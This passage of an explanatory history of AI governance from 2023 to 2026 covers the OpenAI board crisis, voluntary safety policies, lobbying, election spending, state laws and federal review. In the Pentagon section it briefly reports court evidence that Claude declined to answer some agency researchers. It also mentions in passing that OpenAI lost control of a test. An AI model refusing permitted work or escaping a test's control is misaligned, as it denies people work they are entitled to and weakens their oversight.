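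On Friday, November 17, the four directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid", but gave no examples. OpenAI named Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, as interim chief executive (OpenAI, 2023). Brockman lost his seat on the board and resigned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning that OpenAI, his company's most important partner, was about to dismiss Altman, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

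By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to employ Altman's team, according to Luciano-Adams's (2026) trial report, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. OpenAI's investors were pressing for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal.

On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, who had run the video streaming company Twitch. They also approached Anthropic's Dario Amodei about a deal that might have led to a merger, but he declined to discuss it. By Monday morning Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to any colleagues who wanted to follow.

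On Monday employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* counted nearly 500 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed, and he later testified that he had feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

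Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, but the other three directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined. OpenAI announced that Microsoft had received a non-voting observer seat. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had rejected some candidates for the new board and approved others. He had proposed mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Taylor testified that the outgoing directors had formally made the appointments.

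Many employees had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy up to $1 billion of existing shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that Altman's dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that it was back on as soon as he returned. If the 770 employees had sold the full $1 billion in shares, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, though other shareholders could sell too.

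After dismissing Altman, OpenAI's directors could not make employees stay and work for his replacement. Microsoft's offer made it much easier for those employees to carry out their threat to leave. Atkins (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* that Nadella acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. Toner testified that the offer had made the threat more credible and given Altman "significantly more leverage".

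Money was probably not the only reason for the revolt. Many employees admired Altman, and Toner has said that others feared retaliation if they did not support him. The directors also handled the dismissal badly. Employees wrote that the board was not competent to oversee OpenAI. Nadella, who could not get a clear explanation from the directors, called the affair "amateur city". The directors might have persuaded more people if they had published some of Sutskever's evidence.

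A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its powers but had rushed, without warning key stakeholders or letting Altman answer its concerns. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

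Trust and safety overlap, because a board that cannot trust its chief executive cannot rely on what he tells it about safety. Still, nothing in the evidence suggests that the directors were trying to stop a particular dangerous model, so the crisis does not show how employees and investors would react to a delay that the board could justify with test results.

### Promises that companies could rewrite

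Governments had meanwhile begun collecting *voluntary commitments*, safety promises that companies are not legally required to make and can change on their own. In July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised to test their models before release, with independent experts doing some of the testing. They also promised to protect their most valuable model files from theft and to publish reports on what new models could do. Eight more companies joined in September.

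In September 2023, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary commitment to tie safeguards to what its models can do. For example, if a model could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger security and better protection against misuse before releasing it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies over the following months.

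Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reports that sixteen companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess risks throughout an AI system's life, define which risks would be unacceptable, and not develop or release a system if they could not reduce its risks enough. Each company would set its own limits and judge whether it had crossed them. Bengio welcomed the agreement but said that governments would have to add regulation.

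Less than two weeks later, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that AI companies had "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight. They did not believe that specially designed corporate governance would be enough to change this. The signatories wrote that companies knew a great deal about the dangers and weaknesses of their systems, but had little duty to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said that broad confidentiality agreements often kept employees from warning people, and that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much because they cover illegal acts, while many of the risks in question were legal. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

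OpenAI replied that safety was critical to its business. It said 92 percent of America's 500 largest companies used its products and would not if the products were unsafe. It also said it had an anonymous hotline for employees and had called for regulation early. The argument about customers is partly right, because a bank will not keep paying for a system that leaks its data. But customers mainly care about faults that affect them, and the letter was mostly about harm to others.

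### Shorter tests and later reports

Musk's lawyers argued at the 2026 trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a November 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others it did not need one. The jury decided Musk had sued too late, so it never had to rule on the claim.

OpenAI's loss of safety staff is better established. In 2023 the company created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune later reported that the team never received that much. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI disbanded the team soon afterwards. Later that year it dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. According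 to The Mendocino Voice, Rosie Campbell, a member of that team, testified at the trial that OpenAI's focus had shifted from research towards products. OpenAI had offered the team's members other jobs, but Campbell found none in which she could continue the work.

Testing periods seem to have become shorter too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave employees and outside testers only days to test its newest models, whereas some testers had six months with GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. This may well be true of routine checks, but one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

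Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the first safety document for it until about three weeks later. Google called the early release experimental and said that it had tested the model. Because of the delay, people were already using the model before outsiders could check the company's reasoning.

Some companies reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival was less careful. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it might lower its requirements if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent protections, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and urge the American government to act. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025. It promised to announce any change, to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase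 the overall risk, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The reasoning makes sense for a single company. If a competitor is already selling a dangerous system, a careful company that holds back loses customers and may protect nobody. But when every company reserves this right, the least careful one can start a race to the bottom by lowering the standard for all of them. The conditions that Anthropic and OpenAI attached should slow that race, though each company would decide for itself whether it had met them.

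### Safety policies as first versions

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) defended such policies against the charge that they were vague and easy to change. He compared them to what software companies call a minimum viable product, a basic first version that they release early and improve as they see how people use it. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company shortly after he published his argument.

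Karnofsky contrasted AI with nuclear power, where regulators can quantify the risk of damage to the reactor core. No one can yet do this for the risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. It would require knowing which steps AI makes easier, for what kind of attacker and with which weapon, and the systems that cause most concern do not exist yet. Karnofsky thought reliable methods could take decades to develop. He considered it unrealistic to stop AI development for that long, but he did not want companies to continue without restrictions. With a rough policy, they could at least try something, find its flaws and improve it. He suggested that critics worry less about a policy's lack of rigour and more about how often the company revises it and whether the company eventually answers the questions it left open.

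This is a reasonable defence of the first policies, since the alternative in 2023 was usually no policy at all. The comparison with products is weaker for improving the policies. Customers push a company to fix a faulty product, as Fairchild's did, but a safety policy has no customers to do the same. The company may not notice for years that its policy would fail to prevent a rare disaster, but it will notice every week of delay that the policy causes. Revisions may therefore remove the parts that cause delay, whether or not they were useful.

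Outsiders can judge Karnofsky's argument by whether companies' changes strengthen or weaken their safeguards. Some changes have added detail about which abilities companies test for and what they will do about them. Others have loosened the companies' promises. These include the provisions about careless rivals and Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally.

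### OpenAI's bargain with California

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to replace its structure with one more familiar to investors. It needed approval from the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, because they protect the assets and purposes of charities. Unions, nonprofits and some competitors urged California to refuse. In May OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, the part of the proposal that opponents had objected to most.

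The final agreement, in October 2025, turned OpenAI's for-profit company into a public benefit corporation and replaced the limits on investors' profits with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake and Microsoft 27 percent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Weber, Renbarger and Dotan (2025), in *OpenAI's Challenge*, reported that Microsoft had accepted a reduction in its stake from 32.5 percent in exchange for rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

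Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Under terms agreed in 2023, investors and the nonprofit would together receive the first $275 billion. That included $92 billion for Microsoft and about $6 billion for the nonprofit, which would also get everything above $275 billion. The nonprofit now gets 26 percent from the first dollar. The comparison below ignores later share sales and differences in timing.

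| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the 2023 terms | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $852 billion | $583 billion | $222 billion |

The last row uses investors' 2026 valuation of OpenAI. The 2023 terms also raised the limits on investors' returns by 20 percent a year from 2025, so the nonprofit would have had to wait for ever larger profits. After four such increases, the old terms would have become better for the nonprofit at about $750 billion, up from $363 billion. The nonprofit therefore gave up most of the gains from an enormous success in return for much more money from a moderate one.

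The change also affects safety. OpenAI had originally argued that unlimited returns might tempt investors to support a catastrophic gamble, but the new shares put no limit on returns. The nonprofit now holds the same kind of shares as the investors it is supposed to restrain, and most of its wealth depends on the share price.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was ready to sue OpenAI before it accepted his conditions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI’s Promise to Stay in California Helped Clear the Path* (2025). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would control the company and appoint its board, and a safety committee could halt the release of new models. OpenAI also guaranteed the independence of the nonprofit's board and promised to give Bonta's office at least three weeks' notice before the nonprofit agreed to major changes in the company's structure or mission. In September,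 after reports of suicides by people who had talked with ChatGPT for long periods, Bonta and his Delaware counterpart had written that OpenAI and the wider industry were not where they needed to be on safety. OpenAI then announced parental controls and other protections for children.

OpenAI also had leverage. For months it had presented itself as central to California's economy and suggested that it might leave if Bonta blocked the plan. It published reports on AI's importance to the state and hired well-connected Democrats, and the mayor of San Francisco called Bonta to stress how much the city needed the company. About two weeks before the deal, Altman told Bonta that he wanted to stay in California and would not sue the state. The Wall Street Journal reports that this conversation was decisive, and the agreement included a promise to remain and expand there.

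Biogen had bargained with Cambridge in a similar way over its gene-splicing laboratory, but it accepted inspections because it needed to be near the city's universities. OpenAI would also have found it hard to leave, since its employees lived around San Francisco and many could have joined a competitor nearby. Its threat to leave may have worked because Bonta would have faced the blame if it had left, while the benefits of a stricter agreement were uncertain and would have gone to people all over the world.

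The conditions have an obvious weakness, because by May 2026 seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chaired the safety committee. If that committee halts a profitable model, it may face the same employees and investors who defeated the directors in 2023. But a state official can now go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement, an advantage those directors lacked.

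## Lawmakers and an industry they depend on, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI could bargain with California because the state wanted the company to stay. In 2023 few governments had much to lose by regulating an AI company. By 2026 the leading companies were funding election campaigns, their building projects were showing up in national growth figures, and the American military was using their models. This gave lawmakers reasons to regulate the companies lightly. Lawmakers still passed some binding rules, though these were often weaker than the ones they had first proposed.

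### Lobbying in Brussels and Sacramento

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Its draft put the strictest duties on risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no special rules for general-purpose models. Time magazine later reported that when European lawmakers considered adding such rules, OpenAI told officials that GPT-3, its main model in 2022, was not high-risk in itself. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to regulate AI. About a week later he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

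European start-ups may have had more influence. Mistral, a Paris company only a few months old, had a former French digital minister as an adviser and shareholder. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. They wanted Europe to have its own AI companies and feared that strict rules would leave the market to the Americans. Under the compromise negotiators reached that December, developers must document their general-purpose models. If training a model used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, they must also test it for severe risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Less than three months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the European Parliament complained that the argument about European independence had benefited an American company.

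In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in applying the EU AI Act. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and EU lawmakers later agreed to a delay. This was partly due to lobbying and partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. Without those standards, some firms could not have known whether they were obeying the law.

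California had a similar fight over SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. For models costing more than $100 million to train, it would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and said such rules should come from Congress. Wiener accepted amendments, several of them suggested by Anthropic, that removed a proposed regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

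The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill covered only the most expensive models, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The objection is reasonable, but a governor who mainly feared losing the companies could have made it too.

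### Rival donors in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the laws by giving to super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It wanted a light federal framework instead of state laws. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that two former members of Congress founded Public First to support candidates who favoured regulation, and that Meta set up its own group to oppose state rules.

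Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of that network, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the money on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Such a condition may not change much, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free up other donations for campaigning.

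The sums and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which took Public First's total from the group itself.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
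| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, a New York assemblyman, had written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. Leading the Future lost some of its support because of the victory. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million.

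Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, about two fifths of it on Bores's race, but that by late October they had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. AI had become unpopular, and on Election Day two thirds of voters told pollsters that it would do society more harm than good.

Leading the Future won 41 races, but that record is less impressive than it looks because many of its candidates had safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, also backed likely winners. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Public First won less often, but its winners included Wiener and the lawmaker who wrote Colorado's AI law.

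Money does not guarantee a politician's support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. But blocking a new law is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027. Supporters of regulation will therefore need at least four Republicans, while opponents will need only 41 senators of either party.

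### What a slowdown would cost

Politicians also have to think about what a slower AI industry would do to the economy. Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) that Americans are spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, or roughly 2.5 percent of GDP. The spending above the earlier trend comes to 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumed that three quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to American output, leaving about 0.3 percent of GDP.

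Furman put these figures into the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which allows for effects such as higher interest rates, and again found that GDP rose by about 0.3 percent. The boom in AI shares has also made their owners richer and more willing to spend. With that effect included, GDP rose by 0.6 percent and the unemployment rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points. If both booms ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession", though he stresses that the result comes from one model. The model also treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, so it could miss a financial panic.

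The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that some economists credited AI spending with 39 or even 92 percent of American economic growth in 2025, while others later put its contribution as low as zero. Trump and his advisers saw the high figures as a reason not to regulate AI.

Even on Furman's figures, a slowdown would be politically damaging. Half a percentage point of growth in a $31 trillion economy is about $155 billion, and most presidents would face voters soon after losing it. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared, so a slowdown would also shrink many people's retirement savings. Voters would know which rule to blame without ever seeing the accident it had prevented. Lower interest rates might eventually help housing and other industries, though probably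 too late to help the politicians who had voted for the rule.

This argument is much stronger against a long pause than against ordinary safety rules, since a company that has to publish its test results can still build data centres. Lobbyists use the argument against both. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, mostly in taxes on the growth CCIA expects from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

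### A voluntary review with private rules

Governments also depend on AI companies for knowledge. Officials can't judge a model without access to it, and the people who understand it best usually work for its developer. In spring 2026 the White House drafted an executive order that would let developers show the government their most capable models before release. Officials were concerned about cybersecurity because new models had become very good at finding flaws in software.

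*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House invited company leaders to the signing of an AI executive order on May 21, then cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. Sacks worried that a voluntary review could become a licence requirement in practice, and that the delay from reviews would help China. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken with Trump. Trump said that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that.

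Frazier and Rozenshtein thought this objection was out of proportion, since the draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. They did accept that a 90-day review puts companies that take part at a real disadvantage, because they release their models later than companies that don't. The government might also lack the staff for the reviews. In one recent period, companies had released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under review at any time with 90-day reviews, compared with about two with 30-day reviews.

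Trump signed a revised order on June 2, with a review period that was now up to 30 days, although some in the industry had wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls this a minor win for the industry and finds the rest of the order substantially the same. The order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would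 choose together.

An analysis in Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners can have a model to themselves, so the many reports that the 30 days came before public release were mistaken. A company that joined might therefore give the government lasting influence over who gets its product. The government already had other ways to press companies. That same month it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company had strengthened their security, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

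On August 4 officials presented the finished framework, which they did not plan to publish, to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such an important technology. Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend, since publishing them might help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. It is harder to see why the list of covered companies or the steps of the review should be secret.

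Smaller companies had more practical complaints. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. This spares the developers of open-weight models a review, but some of them fear that customers will prefer models with the government's approval. Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. In the letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. The next day, CBS News reported in *White House framework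 for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published the framework.

### The Pentagon as a customer

A government that buys AI can also press a company to remove a safeguard. Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million that barred using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the talks collapsing. OpenAI said its contract also protected against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

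On March 3 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The designations allowed the department to keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, including subcontractors' work. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27 a federal court in California rejected the first designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judge found it both invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional punishment for Anthropic's public statements.

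On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* traces the difference to the wording of the laws. The first law covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person". The majority also held that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on safety. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted evidence that Claude had declined to answer some researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

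The department has a serious argument that an elected government, not its supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful product, and that soldiers could die if a model refused to work in the middle of an operation. Anyone who disagrees with the department's choices can vote or sue. But the department could have bought from a competitor without declaring Anthropic a risk, and the designation gives other suppliers reason to fear that they may lose far more than one contract if they keep a limit on how their products are used. The Minuteman missile's contractor had used its buying power to get a more reliable transistor. The Pentagon also wanted a reliable product, but it considered the supplier's safeguard a source of unreliability.

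### The laws that passed anyway

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
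| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and have auditors check it | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

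Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Europe's threshold. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and it protects employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. New York is creating an office to oversee the companies its law covers.

SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety policy partly binding, because the state can fine the company for ignoring it. The company can still weaken the policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A $1 million fine is tiny for a company with billions in revenue, so the law depends more on embarrassment and on what employees and officials can learn from the reports.

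The technology industry has tried to get Congress to override state laws like these, a step called *pre-emption*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a larger bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and cut some federal broadband money for states whose laws his administration considered too strict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts had become law by the end of November 2026. State AI laws therefore remained in force unless a court ruled against them.

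The pressure has helped weaken or stop some state AI legislation without a new federal law. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill with duties much like SB 53's passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote and plans to reintroduce it.

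The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The original version would have stopped states from newly requiring AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. That ban would have overlapped with much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. After the election, Trahan published an outline of what she calls "floor preemption", which would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not yet accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

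In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine Reason objected that the ban would make some of today's AI illegal. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. A pause of that kind would impose most of the economic cost that Furman estimated, far more than the FRONTIER Act, which would impose very little of it.

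### When large companies want rules

So far the danger has been that companies make the rules too weak. Some people also fear that large companies will get strict rules passed that they can afford to follow and small competitors cannot. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps newcomers out.

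The simplest way safety rules can favor large companies is by imposing fixed costs. Suppose every AI developer has to spend $10 million a year on safety reports, lawyers and audits. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. The large company might gain more from losing a competitor than it spends on compliance, even if the reports make nobody safer.

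Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, seems to have helped Google, although many of the law's supporters had hoped to restrain companies of its size. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, the market among those suppliers became about 17 percent more concentrated, and Google gained market share. The study shows that a rule aimed at powerful companies can help them, but not that the law was a mistake, since it also gave people more privacy.

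Sacks made the accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, calling its advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to the law firm Jones Walker. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. For those companies, the hypothetical $10 million cost would be less than 2 percent of revenue. Anthropic also sells its models to many start-ups, so it would lose customers if regulation drove them out of business.

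That is a reasonably good answer to the charge for SB 53, though it does not show what Anthropic's motives were. A company of any size that already does most of what a law requires will spend less to comply than a careless competitor. It may support the law because it thinks the public needs protection, because the law would hurt its competitors, or, like DuPont with CFCs, for both reasons. Whatever the company's motives, outsiders can still judge the law by what it does.

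Most large AI companies have acted as if regulation would hurt them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI's president gave $25 million to a group that campaigned against state rules. Their opposition is hard to explain if regulation would mainly protect the leading companies. They might still prefer a weak federal law that overrides stricter state ones. Such a law would save them money but do less to exclude competitors than Stigler's theory suggests.

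Differences between state laws can also favour large companies. Matt Schruers, who leads the CCIA, argues that small businesses suffer most because they can't afford lawyers in every state and may withdraw from some. Fiefia replies that states have acted because Congress has not. He sees the three-year freeze on state laws that some in Washington want as "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Both are partly right. A single national rule would help small firms most, but Schruers's members would also save money if that rule were weak.

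The federal review framework is easier to criticise as regulatory capture than the state laws are. Officials briefed a select group of companies on it, and competitors who were not briefed could not find out what they would have to do to qualify. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that serve as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In September the administration added a voluntary accord with some of the largest AI companies.

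Publishing the rules and exempting small companies both make capture less likely, but exemptions also have a drawback. Nielsen pointed out that small teams can often overtake a frontier model within a few years. A threshold based on revenue would exempt them from the heaviest duties, and one based on computing power might not cover their models at all. Newsom raised this objection to SB 1047, and the law he signed a year later is open to the same objection.

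## AI companies call for a slower pace and sell shares, 2026

The new laws required little, so how carefully a company developed frontier AI in 2026 still depended mainly on its own policies. Those policies changed a lot during the year. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, then asked for laws that could stop it, called on the whole industry to slow down, and sold shares to the public. OpenAI paused work on its next model after losing control of a test, and later released it.

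### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to wait if it did not have the necessary safeguards ready for a more dangerous model. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

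On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed that requirement. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on every developer. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

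Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems with the old policy. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Some of the safeguards for later models might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described a level of security that would stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, and judged that nobody could yet achieve it.

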